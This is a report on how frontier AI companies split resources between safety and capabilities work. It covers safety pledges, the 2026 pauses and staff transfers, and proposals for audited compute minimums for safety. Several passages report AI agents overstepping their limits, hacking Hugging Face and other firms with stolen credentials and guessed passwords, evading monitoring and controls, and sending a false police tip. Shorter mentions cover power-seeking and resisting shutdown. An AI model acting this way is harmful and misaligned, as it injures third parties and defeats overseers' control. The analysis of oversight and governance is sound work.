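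Amodei accepts that competition also drives a "very real" race to the bottom. He admits that leading gives a company more influence over its rivals but also speeds up the whole field. TheZvi thinks the added influence doesn't justify the speedup, because Anthropic encourages its rivals to race toward superintelligence as well as toward better safety, and even the best current safety practices are inadequate. He also doubts some of the recruitment evidence, because candidates may praise a practice mainly to show Anthropic that they would fit in.

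Whether Anthropic's approach reduces risk overall depends on how much it has sped up AI development. Nobody can observe an industry without Anthropic, so neither its supporters nor its critics can prove their case. Amodei says the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. If so, both its leaders' values and its commercial incentives shape what it does.

### Which topics get money

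Incentives affect which safety topics companies research as well as how much they spend. In 2024, Delaney and colleagues predicted which topics companies would fund by examining how each would affect a company's reputation, its ability to meet regulations and the usefulness of its products.

| Topic | Reason to fund it | Reason not to | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | Makes products more helpful | Advanced methods take years to pay off | Continued funding, mostly for quick results |
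| Robustness | Allows use in high-stakes settings | Can reduce peak performance | Continued funding |
| Interpretability | Attracts researchers; may help explain decisions to regulators | Customers barely notice it | Continued funding |
| Tests for dangerous abilities or aims | Help companies satisfy regulators | A bad result is embarrassing | Continued funding |
| Honesty | Makes AI more reliable in medicine and finance | Some of the work is very theoretical | More funding if results are promising |
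| Unlearning | Helps with privacy law | Doesn't improve the product | Somewhat more funding |
| Tendencies to seek power | Prevents future accidents | Limits may make agents less useful | More funding once models show the problem |
| Control of misaligned models | Lets a company use models it can't fully trust | Suggests its models may have bad intentions | More funding if outsiders show it works |
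| Interactions between AI systems | Agents need to cooperate | Hard to say who caused a failure | Neglect |
| Model organisms | Little commercial benefit | Alarming headlines and legal risk | Neglect |
| Safety by design | Little benefit for current products | Would mean replacing current methods | Neglect |

Research on power-seeking shows the conflict between safety and profit most clearly. A company might want an agent to run a supply chain, which requires it to plan far ahead and pursue a goal persistently. The same tendencies could lead a more capable agent to gather resources or resist being stopped. A restriction that makes the agent safer may make it worse at the job customers are paying for.

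The prediction about control was right, since OpenAI and Anthropic now both work on it. The prediction about interactions between AI systems may be out of date, because companies now use many agents themselves. If those agents interact badly, the companies will be among the first to suffer.

Anthropic's researchers pioneered work on model organisms even though it was against companies' usual interests. Delaney and colleagues left the values of founders and employees out of their analysis, partly because they expected profit to matter more as the stakes grew. Their method probably predicts the behavior of an average company better than it predicts Anthropic's.

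For donors and governments, the most useful part of the analysis is its list of topics companies are likely to neglect. A grant for making chatbots more reliable may pay for work that a company would have done anyway. This is less likely with a grant for safety by design, though that research may be less likely to succeed.

### Rival explanations

The simplest alternative explanation is that some leaders think the risk is small. That fits Mistral, whose leaders play down the danger and which has published no relevant safety research. Beliefs may explain part of the difference between Mistral and Anthropic, but they can't explain why xAI has published no such research either, since Musk thinks the danger is serious. Beliefs and incentives are also hard to separate, because people who profit from fast progress have a reason to convince themselves that it is safe.

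A shortage of trained researchers would explain why companies don't hire more of them. METR's trouble finding staff supports this, although companies can pay far more. If nearly every qualified person already has a job, extra money will mostly raise salaries. But a shortage of people doesn't easily explain why OpenAI refused computing power to its Superalignment team, which already had researchers. The surge in applications to MATS also suggests that the shortage is now mainly of experienced people, and companies could reduce it by training more newcomers.

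Another explanation is that safety research needs frontier models and therefore has to happen inside companies. Strauss and colleagues offer some support for this, noting that only the companies have full records of how people use their models and how the models fail, so outsiders can't study accidents that a company doesn't report. But outsiders did the early work on controlling misaligned models, and university researchers still write most of the safety papers. The need for frontier models helps explain who does certain kinds of safety research, but not why a company would spend little on it, since unique access to the models gives the company more opportunity to fund such work.

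Pressure from investors is harder to judge. Anthropic warned investors in its draft prospectus that the returns on safety spending were unclear, which suggests it expected some to object. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that managers probably put short-term revenue growth ahead of long-term safety, and that many AI companies lose money quickly. OpenAI, for example, needed investors to cover its losses in 2025.

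Anthropic's founders control a majority of the votes, so they could give safety more than about 6% of R&D compute even if other shareholders disliked it. But they need outside money for chips and data centres, and investors who can't outvote them can still refuse to buy more shares. The company's flotation offers a rough test. If investor pressure matters, safety's share of compute should fall as the company answers to more shareholders, unless an accident or a new law pushes it up.

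## Safety pledges, and what moved resources in 2026

A company can use a public promise to try to hold itself to more safety work than its incentives favor. Two promises from 2023 are now old enough to judge. OpenAI pledged computing power for research on controlling superhuman AI, and Anthropic pledged to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind.

### OpenAI's Superalignment pledge

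On 5 July 2023, OpenAI announced a Superalignment team led by Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) warned that AI much smarter than people could arrive within the decade and might even cause human extinction. The team's goal was to work out within four years how to control such AI. OpenAI promised this work "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date over the next four years".

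The words "to date" limited OpenAI's pledge to a fifth of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, not a fifth of all its computing power. If it had 100 units then, the pledge was for 20, which would be 10% of the total once the company had 200. It's also unclear whether the 20 units were to be available throughout the four years or used up over that time, at an average of 5 a year. The compute was for the problem, not just for the team. OpenAI called the team its main research bet but expected many other teams to contribute, so it could have counted their work towards the pledge too.

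The team seems to have received very little. Half a dozen people familiar with its work told Fortune in 2024 that OpenAI never allocated the promised compute. daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, which summarises a 2026 New Yorker investigation, puts the team's share of OpenAI's compute at 1% to 2%. If the pledge meant 20 units throughout, that would be 2% of the total only if OpenAI's compute had grown tenfold in the ten months before the team closed, which is hard to believe. If it meant 5 units a year, compute would only have had to grow two and a half times. OpenAI could perhaps make that defence, but it would have to admit that the pledge was much smaller than it sounded.

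Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team soon afterwards. Leike wrote that the team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get compute, according to TheBlaze's *OpenAI created the Superalignment team to help keep superintelligent AI safe*. Altman agreed that OpenAI had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it, but more safety researchers left that summer. He has since made only a vague promise, telling the New Yorker that OpenAI will "run safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects", Tech Brew reports.

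The four years end in July 2027, so OpenAI could in theory still provide the compute. But it set no yearly schedule and named nobody to check its progress, so outsiders had to rely on anonymous sources to learn what had happened. The announcement also advertised for researchers, and some presumably joined partly because of the promised compute.

An earlier promise had a similar weakness. OpenAI's charter said it would stop competing with a safety-minded project that came close to building human-level AI first, and would help it instead. Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, made this his main safety demand when Microsoft invested in 2019. As the deal closed, he found that Microsoft had gained a veto over any merger with such a project, according to Tech Brew. The veto meant that OpenAI could no longer be sure of keeping its promise, even if it had made the promise sincerely.

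### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's promise was stricter because keeping it could have stopped the company's main business. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, sorted models into levels by how much harm they could do and set the safeguards each level required. Anthropic promised to pause training if a model was going to reach a level before that level's safeguards were ready.

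Anthropic dropped this promise in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The new version relies instead on published risk reports and a roadmap of safety goals. Anthropic argued that if one careful company stopped while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the company that stopped would lose the frontier models it needed for safety research.

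Critics answered that the old promise mattered most when keeping it would hurt the company. Amodei himself says American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic may seldom have a lead it considers significant. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical newsletter from Tech Trenches, raises a similar objection to a June 2026 pledge under which Anthropic would slow down only if every rival did. It calls this a pledge "that never has to be kept", arguing that at least one rival will always refuse.

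A reader commenting on StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) used hypothetical numbers to illustrate the case against Anthropic stopping alone. In this example, AI has an 80% chance of turning out well if Anthropic builds it quickly and a 60% chance if a rival does, so Anthropic would lower the chance by 20 percentage points by stopping.

But that assumes Anthropic would win if it stayed in the race. If it has only an even chance of winning, the overall chance of a good outcome is 70%. If Anthropic's presence also makes everyone hurry, and this lowers that chance by ten percentage points whoever wins, staying in the race is no better than leaving it. Every other company can also believe that it is the careful one, and if they all do, none of them will stop.

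Amodei says Anthropic would still stop if it came to believe AI can't be built safely. The blogger thezvi objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei doesn't explain why he expects to notice if that becomes true. Version 3.0 makes this gap more serious, because the old policy at least tied a pause to stated safeguards, while this promise depends on what the company's leaders believe.

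### The Hugging Face attack and the first pauses

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test, using stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its agents were responsible (KTVU, *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*). OpenAI's monitoring had failed to warn the researchers running the test (Fortune, 2026, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*). Several safety experts thought the models might have become dangerous enough that OpenAI's own policy required it to halt temporarily (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*).

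On 18 August, OpenAI said it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling", according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. For two weeks it had stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, on models meant for release, and used the time to secure its research environments and extend its monitoring. Its largest planned training run was still on hold at the time of the announcement, and OpenAI restarted it ten days later. The company also moved engineers to security, part of a wider shift of resources towards safety that Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*.

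After reviewing 141,000 test runs, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that Claude had broken into three organisations, KTVU reports. In August it moved about 150 product engineers to safety and security work, more than the 119 safety staff Glass.ai had found at the company in March. Product engineers need time to become alignment researchers, so the immediate gain was probably greater in security and monitoring, where ordinary engineering skills are more useful.

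OpenAI paused training of its latest models again in September, after agents got around its controls. On 28 September it halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had raised safety concerns, according to KTVU. By November it had also introduced Control Room, a system that tracks the computing jobs that models run inside the company and lets staff stop them quickly, Inc. Russia reports.

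### Anthropic's November announcement

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted more time to protect its model weights and improve the model's alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic will extend it if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

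Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that they come mainly from teams that make models more capable or run them efficiently, and include some senior technical leaders. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that dozens of people from the same teams had already moved "for the indefinite future".

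If none of the 100 people in the November group were among the 150 product engineers who moved in August, the two groups make up nearly 5% of Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees. The direct loss to capabilities research could be larger than that share suggests, because the November group includes people who build the next models, and few people in the world have their experience.

Anthropic has also done substantial security work. It has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, according to Mathur. It is replacing software from outside suppliers with its own, partly written by Claude. The number of issues is a poor measure of how much safer the company has become, since one serious flaw can matter more than thousands of trivial ones. The benefit of the restricted clusters is easier to judge,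 because they make it harder for a thief to reach the models' weights.

Much of Anthropic's research continues during the delay. Amodei says in a footnote that the company has not paused smaller-scale research, which will let it make up some of the lost time, "but far from all". That research may also be unusually productive now. METR examined Anthropic between August and October and estimated that it was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. The estimate's range was 1.3 to 3 times, according to Tech Trenches, and METR thought about 80% of the speedup probably came from Anthropic's own use of AI.

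Under Anthropic's other new restriction, the company waits 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. During the wait, it can use the model for safety and security work once the model is cleared for internal use. If Anthropic trained four such models a year, the rule would apply for 56 days, or 15% of the year. Its researchers could keep using the previous model during that time, so the rule would slow them only as much as the new model would have sped them up. Amodei wants the law to require a much longer wait.

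### Meta, Google and xAI

Meta, Google and xAI don't appear to have announced comparable training pauses or transfers of staff, although Meta and Google had similar incidents. Meta disclosed on 5 August that one of its Muse models had hacked another company during a test by the security startup Irregular. Meta blamed a misconfiguration that let the model reach the internet. Google's Gemini hacked three companies in May, guessing passwords in one case and finding credentials in a public repository in the other two, according to KTVU. Google disclosed this only in September, after the Wall Street Journal asked about it.

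Meta has since updated its standards for training, testing and releasing its most capable models, and it pointed KSL to changes in how its board oversees the company. It also delayed one model, as Zuckerberg said in September. Google referred KSL to a post by its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, saying the company tested its models appropriately and was working with others on norms. xAI, now also called SpaceXAI, didn't reply.

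Google and Meta may have moved people to safety work without announcing it. Google already had a large safety research group, so it may have needed fewer transfers than OpenAI. But a company that moves a hundred engineers to safety after an embarrassing hack has good reason to announce it, so the silence is some evidence that neither company made a change on the scale of OpenAI's or Anthropic's. Musk agreed with Amodei's call for a slowdown, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*, but xAI has not visibly slowed down.

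### What caused the changes

The Hugging Face attack is the most convincing explanation for OpenAI's August pause. The pause came within a month of the company's admission, and OpenAI used the time to fix the kind of monitoring that had failed. The attack probably influenced Anthropic too, although Amodei says no incident caused the November delay. By then, Anthropic had learned that Claude could break into real organisations. In October it disclosed that its agents had sent a false tip about an unsolved homicide to a Philadelphia police website, KSL reports. At least some of this very likely affected how safe the company thought its next model needed to be.

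Incidents can't be the full explanation, because Google's had no visible effect on its training. Publicity may explain part of the difference. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, so OpenAI couldn't have kept it secret, whereas the public learned about Google's victims only because a newspaper asked questions. The beliefs of the companies' leaders probably matter too.

Employees also put pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic. More than a thousand people at frontier companies had signed the July letter about losing control of AI. In September an Anthropic researcher resigned and called for a pause. Huo (2026) reported in *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* that the resignation and the Hugging Face attack had captured public attention. Employees most clearly changed a decision when researchers' objections helped stop the release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

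The disagreement inside the companies had sharpened by late November. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, more than two dozen people told Axios about it, and many employees no longer believed that OpenAI and Anthropic could safely release their most capable internal models. Some thought future models should stay inside the companies, while others questioned whether to train them at all. According to Inc. Russia, Anthropic replied that withholding a model from the public doesn't make it safe, because the risks remain when its own staff use it.

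Other well-known protests came too late to explain the first moves. David Robinson resigned from OpenAI in October, two months after its first pause. According to Tom's Hardware, he argued that the company fixed safety problems only after they appeared, and he cited a "kill switch" that had failed to stop a rogue agent. He wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear engineering and aviation, which build in backups so that no single failure can cause a disaster. He also said he should have stayed and fought for change, but that OpenAI moved too fast for that to be realistic.

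The three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October wrote that "fear and unclear rules stymie AI safety work". OpenAI disputes their account of the dismissals. But if other employees now think they could lose their jobs for speaking up, the company has weakened one of the pressures that made it hold back Astra.

The White House accord probably moved very few resources. President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI) signed the 308-word document in late September. It calls on advanced AI labs to follow safety protocols and set up internal teams to monitor their own progress. The accord is voluntary, and the White House didn't tell KSL how it would check what the companies do. Sarah Myers West, a former adviser to the Federal Trade Commission, pointed out that the voluntary commitments made under President Biden had at least included specific guidelines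 for tests and transparency reports.

OpenAI had announced its first pause six weeks before the accord, and Anthropic had already moved its 150 engineers. All six companies signed, but only those two are known to have paused training or transferred staff on a large scale. Amodei says the accord recommends steps similar to Anthropic's use of embedded evaluators, so it may still have helped spread that practice. After the false police tip, the White House told Anthropic that reporting such incidents was "not optional". This was firmer than the accord, but it concerns disclosure and doesn't require anyone to spend more on safety.

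### Whether stock-market listings mattered

Going public could make a company more or less cautious about releasing models. Investors expect better models, and a company that delays one may lose customers to a rival. But investors also have reason to worry about an accident that could bring lawsuits or a government ban. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI both called for slower AI development on 12 September, and OpenAI planned to delay its listing, according to NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026). Without a listing to prepare for, OpenAI may have found it easier to hold back Astra later that month.

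Some critics think commercial motives explain the calls for a slowdown. In *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, Albergotti (2026) argues that spending billions on a race to build the biggest model may not be a good sales pitch. This argument has some merit because frontier companies are short of chips. If Anthropic delays a huge training run, it can in principle use the chips to serve paying customers, so the delay may cost less than it seems.

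The reader who defended Anthropic's refusal to stop alone suggested a further reason. OpenAI and Anthropic have made it harder to train a cheaper model on a better model's answers, a practice called "distillation". If Chinese companies are falling behind as a result, American ones can slow down with less fear of losing their lead. This is speculation, but it fits the racing models in which a company with a larger lead can be more cautious.

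Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November, so their price also offers weak evidence of how investors see the delay. On the day of Amodei's essay, the shares closed 15.9% higher, at $106.45. The essay can't account for the whole rise, because a major stock index was adding the company that day and funds that track the index had to buy the shares. The prospectus had also mentioned the delay a month earlier, so investors may already have allowed for it. Still, they clearly didn't treat the announcement as a disaster.

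### The charge that it is marketing

Tech Trenches makes the most detailed case that Anthropic's announcements are mainly publicity. Outsiders never saw the original November date, and they won't be able to see when pretraining begins. Anthropic also decides for itself when its security is good enough. Its prospectus of 26 October listed the delay among the risks to investors, but after the flotation the company presented it as leadership. Anthropic also kept releasing models, with Claude Opus 5.5 appearing ten days after Amodei's September essay and two more on 9 November, ten days before the flotation.

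The newsletter also says that warnings about AI's dangers have repeatedly come close to a product launch or financing event, though it acknowledges that it can't prove anyone planned this. The timing is weak evidence of planning. Anthropic released models in September, October and November, so almost any essay that autumn would have appeared within a few weeks of a release.

A reader of StanislavKrym's post raised a more serious doubt, that the delay may have been an ordinary gap in the schedule. Companies don't pretrain models continuously, and if Anthropic had just finished pretraining one, it might have spent the next six weeks improving that model anyway. An outsider can't rule this out without seeing the original plan. Another reader replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause, which is plausible given how many people at these companies have recently talked to reporters.

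On balance, the prospectus is evidence that the delay happened. It said that Anthropic had recently decided to delay pretraining a new model "for more than a month", which roughly matches the six weeks. Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic really did move something, because a false statement to investors could bring legal penalties. The company was also admitting a weakness just before it sold shares, when it had a strong reason to look fast.

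Other sacrifices are hard to explain as advertising. Anthropic held back its model Mythos from February to June 2026, and Amodei later wrote that the company had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result. Anthropic has also delayed the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improve, and limited the internal use of one model until it has done more tests, according to Rojas. Scripps News quotes Amodei as saying that such setbacks have led to "costly delays". OpenAI also gave up sales when it shelved Astra. It did so only after serious failures, but it could have released the model with a reassuring statement, as technology companies often do.

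The 14-day rule looks more like marketing. Amodei doesn't say that anyone will log which projects use a new model, so a breach might never be discovered. Anthropic also decides what counts as safety work, which is exempt from the rule, and it could easily classify a project on making agents more reliable either way.

OpenAI's statement of 30 November is weaker still. A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and Brockman proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). They gave no number or date for the limits and named no one to enforce them. OpenAI has given up nothing for the proposal so far, though it may lead to something useful.

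The accusation that this is marketing is therefore partly right. Both companies publicise their restraint when it suits them and describe it more generously than an auditor would. But they also gave up something real when they held back models and transferred engineers. The critics' stronger argument is that outsiders can't tell how much the companies gave up.

### What will last

The table lists the main changes and how easily each company could undo them.

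| Change | Position in early December 2026 | How easy to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's two-week pause and its hold on the largest training run | Over since August | Already reversed |
| OpenAI's delay of GPT-6.1 Astra | No public release so far | OpenAI can release it when it decides that its standards are met |
| OpenAI's extra monitoring and Control Room | In use | Easy to cut back, though much of the cost of building them is already spent |
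| Anthropic's transfer of about 150 product engineers | No known end date | Managers could move them back next quarter |
| Anthropic's transfer of dozens, then more than 100, from teams such as pretraining | The first group moved "for the indefinite future"; the second is still moving | Managers could move them back next quarter |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | Until at least January | Ends when Anthropic is satisfied |
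| Anthropic's 14-day wait | An experiment | Anthropic can lengthen it or drop it |
| Anthropic's 18,000 security fixes | Done | Permanent, though new software will have new flaws |
| Anthropic's restricted clusters | In use and expanding | Unlikely to be undone, since they also protect trade secrets |

The security improvements are the most likely to last, because Anthropic would want to protect its models from theft even if it didn't care about catastrophe. The changes that slow capabilities research are much easier to reverse, and they put a company at the greatest disadvantage when a rival gets ahead.

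Staff transfers fall in between. An engineer who spends a year on alignment may develop skills and loyalties that make a move back less likely, and an "indefinite" transfer at least has no set end date. But the company can still reassign these people, and their old teams will want them back when the next large training run begins.

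## Proposals to fix a minimum share for safety

Managers can reverse many of the changes made in 2026 whenever they choose. A binding minimum for safety work would limit that freedom. The best-known proposed minimum comes from a 2024 article in the journal Science by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers. As Gan notes, they wanted companies to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on making AI safe and using it ethically.

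Bengio, Hinton and their colleagues argued that safety research was lagging far behind the effort to make AI more powerful. They based their proposed minimum, one-third of AI R&D spending, on a judgment about priorities rather than a calculation. It would make safety one of a company's main research activities, with at most two dollars going to other R&D for every dollar spent on safety.

A fixed share is practical because safety spending grows with a company's research, and nobody has to agree first on how likely a catastrophe is. But there is no reason a third should be the right amount. In the invented example of four racing firms, the best safety budget for society was $5.5 billion per firm, whether a firm's R&D budget was $10 billion or $50 billion.

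Ethical use could include work on everyday harms such as bias, so a company could meet the one-third minimum and do little more about catastrophic risk than it does now. Spending a third of the budget also needn't mean using a third of the compute, because the budget covers salaries as well. If the rule did apply to compute, Anthropic would have to raise safety's share of its R&D compute more than fivefold from the 6% it reported for a week in July 2026.

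### A minimum share of computing power

The most detailed proposal sets the minimum in compute instead of money. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, written a week after the employees' letter of July 2026, suggests that the US government require frontier companies to use at least 25% of their compute for safety research and at least 70% to serve customers. That would leave at most 5% for capabilities research, so safety would get at least five-sixths of R&D compute, far more than a third.

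The safety minimum would start much lower, at about 5% of all compute. The AI Futures Project chose that level so that little harm would follow even if companies effectively used that whole share for capabilities. Regulators would raise the minimum only once the rule seemed to be producing useful safety research. The group credits the idea to Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic scientist, and calls its proposals tentative, having spent less than a week on them.

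Companies could also meet the minimum by donating compute to outside safety nonprofits. The 5% starting level would equal about $450 million of Anthropic's compute and infrastructure spending in the first half of 2026, more than six times what METR raised in commitments in the six months to August. A rule like this could help outside researchers more than any grant programme the companies have offered so far.

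### Checking how companies use their chips

These proposals work only if someone can check what the chips are being used for. Dean and Larsen set out a method in November 2026. A company would first log every job that runs on its chips, recording the type of chip, the hours of chip time used, and who ran the job. For research jobs, the log would also include the code and data. For jobs that run a finished model, it would include the model's identity, the amount of text processed, and, unless the customer's contract forbids keeping it, the transcript. If an AI agent started a job, the log would link the job to that agent.

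The company would then convert the hours into a common unit, because a new chip does much more work in an hour than an old one. AI systems and human reviewers would sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else. The company would also estimate how much of its hardware was idle, including spare machines and new racks not yet in use.

The company would then publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error and short descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it had not counted as capabilities work. An outside auditor would check the disclosure against the company's records.

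Dean and Larsen illustrate the effect with two invented disclosures. In the first, capabilities research uses 66% of compute, apparently including the customer use that feeds back into training. In the second, the company has slowed down, and capabilities research uses 20% while customers use 51%. The other 29% would have to cover safeguards, safety and other research, and idle chips. The scheme therefore limits capabilities work directly but doesn't by itself guarantee that any particular share of the remaining compute goes to safety.

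Dean and Larsen think the basic version would not stop a company determined to cheat, which could, for instance, run prohibited work on somebody else's chips. With stronger audits, they think the error could stay at about 6% even if companies tried hard to mislead the auditor. If that means 6% of all compute, a company reporting 20% for capabilities might be using 26%, nearly a third more than it reported. An error of that size is larger than an entire 5% safety minimum, but a 25% minimum would still force a large change.

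Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that almost any rule to slow AI development needs audits like these, including rules that aren't about compute. If a law banned companies from using their newest model for research until it was nine months old, an auditor couldn't confirm that a company was obeying without knowing about all of its chips, because the model could be running on undeclared ones. Similarly, a company required to monitor its agents could switch off the monitoring on undeclared chips.

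Chan and colleagues suggest that governments confidentially collect figures on how companies distribute their compute, and perhaps publish only industry-wide totals. That would protect commercial secrets, but outsiders couldn't use the totals to tell whether a particular company had kept its promises.

### Research that is both safe and useful

Even with a perfect log, it would be unclear which work counts as safety. Suppose researchers train a model to find mistakes in another model's proofs, hoping to catch the other model when it tries to deceive people. This is real alignment work, but they can also use the checker to reward the other model for correct proofs, which makes it better at mathematics.

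Suppose a company uses 5% of its R&D compute for research that only improves safety, 30% for research that improves both safety and capabilities, and 65% for research that only improves capabilities. Under a loose definition, the mixed research counts as safety work, so safety gets 35% and the company already meets a one-third minimum. Under Dean and Larsen's strict definition, the mixed research counts as capabilities work and safety gets 5%.

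The strict definition is harder to exploit, and it would give managers more reason to fund topics that don't improve products, such as safety by design, which companies tend to neglect. But under a 20% cap on capabilities, the proof checker would compete for chips with ordinary training runs, and managers might drop it.

Dean and Larsen admit that they can't define capabilities work precisely. They think the exact definition matters little as long as a company can't get large capabilities gains from compute that isn't counted as capabilities work. This is a good answer for a cap on capabilities but a weaker one for a minimum on safety, which must also exclude harmless but useless work, such as running the same test on the same model ten thousand times.

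### Who should give up the chips

Extra compute for safety has to come from capabilities research or from customers. Gan compares these options in an economic model. In the model, the company starts by devoting 50% of its compute to capabilities research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. At that "full speed", AI goes from automating software engineering to outperforming top human experts in 18 months, while the company's compute doubles every six months.

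The danger in the model is a permanent loss of human control. Part of the risk accumulates each month that a capable AI system exists, and part comes from each increase in capability. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, S. The model multiplies all later risk by e^(−S), so raising S by about 0.69 halves that risk. Half of this learning happens without dedicated compute, and the other half grows with the square root of safety's share of compute. Doubling that share from 5% to 10% therefore speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

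If the total risk built up over the period is H, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). Gan looks for the division of compute that minimizes H while customers lose no more than 11.5% of the services they would have received during the 18 months, or roughly two months' worth.

If the compute for safety comes from customers' share, they get fewer services during the 18 months, but new models arrive on time. Taking it from capabilities research delays everything. Halving that research's share, for example, delays the end of the period by about four months. This gives safety researchers more time, but customers wait longer for better models and for the chips that capabilities research will free up when the period ends.

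The better source of compute for safety, customers or capabilities research, depends mainly on whether customers can use those freed chips. In Gan's baseline, the compute should come from customers alone if they would get more than 63.5% of all compute after the 18 months, and also from capabilities research if they would get less. If all the freed chips can serve customers, the customers' share rises to 95%, so delay sacrifices a lot and the compute should come from customers. If none can, because the chips suit only training, the customers' share stays at 45%, and slowing research sacrifices less for the same safety.

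When customers are paying, a constant safety share of 14.8% cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 58%. A share that starts at more than a third of all compute and falls back to 5% by the halfway point cuts it to 51%. If the starting probability is 25%, this second plan cuts it to 14%. Both starting probabilities are guesses, but the plan cuts the total risk H by about half in either case.

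### What the model assumes

These percentages are not forecasts. The AI Futures Project chose the 75% for illustration in a worked example, which also supposed that strict risk limits could reduce the probability to 40%. Gan interprets this reduction as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start and sets the productivity of safety research to match, so the model assumes that safety research works well. It also assumes that the danger ends after 18 months.

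Other assumptions decide who should pay. The table lists the ones that matter most.

| Assumption | Gan's baseline | When the answer changes |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research's share of compute at full speed | 50% | Above 64%, research should pay whatever customers can use; below 42%, customers should pay either way |
| How much extra compute speeds up research | Pace grows with the square root of compute (exponent 0.5) | With an exponent below 0.31, research should pay; above 0.85, customers should |
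| How much customers value extra service | Value grows with the square root of service | If it grows with the fourth root, research should pay |
| Safety learning that needs no dedicated compute | Half | If it is nine-tenths, research should pay |

The first of these is the easiest to check. Gan calculates from Anthropic's filing that at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers. That is above 64%, so the chips should come from capabilities research, although the 73% also includes free users and some safety work. OpenAI's research share was above 64% in 2024, at about three-quarters, but fell below it in 2025, to about half.

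Gan also assumes that the regulator can see exactly how a company uses its chips and can enforce any division, which is what Dean and Larsen are trying to make possible. Gan tests what happens if the regulator must fix the shares without knowing how safety research works. The losses are largest when safety research also raises capabilities. If the regulator doesn't know about this overlap, the probability of catastrophe can be up to 5.9 percentage points higher than under an informed choice. In the cases without overlap, the increase is at most 0.15 points.

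The model also gives a reason to doubt that a minimum should stay constant. Early safety research does more good because it reduces all the risk still to come, and customers give up less for it because the company has fewer chips and weaker models to offer them. The AI Futures Project also considers a constant percentage second best, but for nearly the opposite reason. A constant percentage would slow development mostly at the beginning, and the group wants the extra time near the end, when highly capable AI could help with alignment.

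The two views are compatible because Gan addresses when to do safety research, while the AI Futures Project addresses when to slow down. But both depend on how much more productive safety research becomes as AI improves. In Gan's model, the case for favoring safety over customers early on can reverse only if the productivity of safety research more than triples over the 18 months. Productivity could rise that much if AI agents take over most of the work.

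### Conditions instead of shares

Some proposals would let companies divide their resources as they like, provided they meet certain conditions. In November 2026, Amodei named five principles for American legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI systems improving AI without people), and pacing the frontier. None of them sets a minimum share of resources for safety. He wants federal law to set a minimum that states can go beyond, and he doesn't think obeying it should protect a company from lawsuits.

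Whether such a law changes anything will depend on its details. thezvi supports risk assessments but doubts that anyone could write a requirement that xAI or Meta would find hard to game. He says even Anthropic wrote one document to satisfy California's law and a different one "for real". A company can therefore meet a requirement only on paper, much as it can meet a quota by relabelling other research as safety research.

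The AI Futures Project would ideally replace minimum shares with a limit on risk. Outside assessors with employee-level access would estimate how likely each company was to cause a catastrophe, and the government would require the company to keep that likelihood below, say, 1% a month. A company could then choose the cheapest way to become safer, such as better monitoring or a slower but more transparent type of model, and would have no reason to fill a quota with useless experiments.

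Nobody knows how to measure the risk of losing control of AI, so under a limit of 1% a month, companies would press the assessors for a lower estimate. The limit is also extremely lax by the standards of other industries. The AI Futures Project compares it with American aviation rules, which allow a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight hour. A monthly limit also might not reward research that takes years to produce results, whereas a minimum share for safety would at least fund it.

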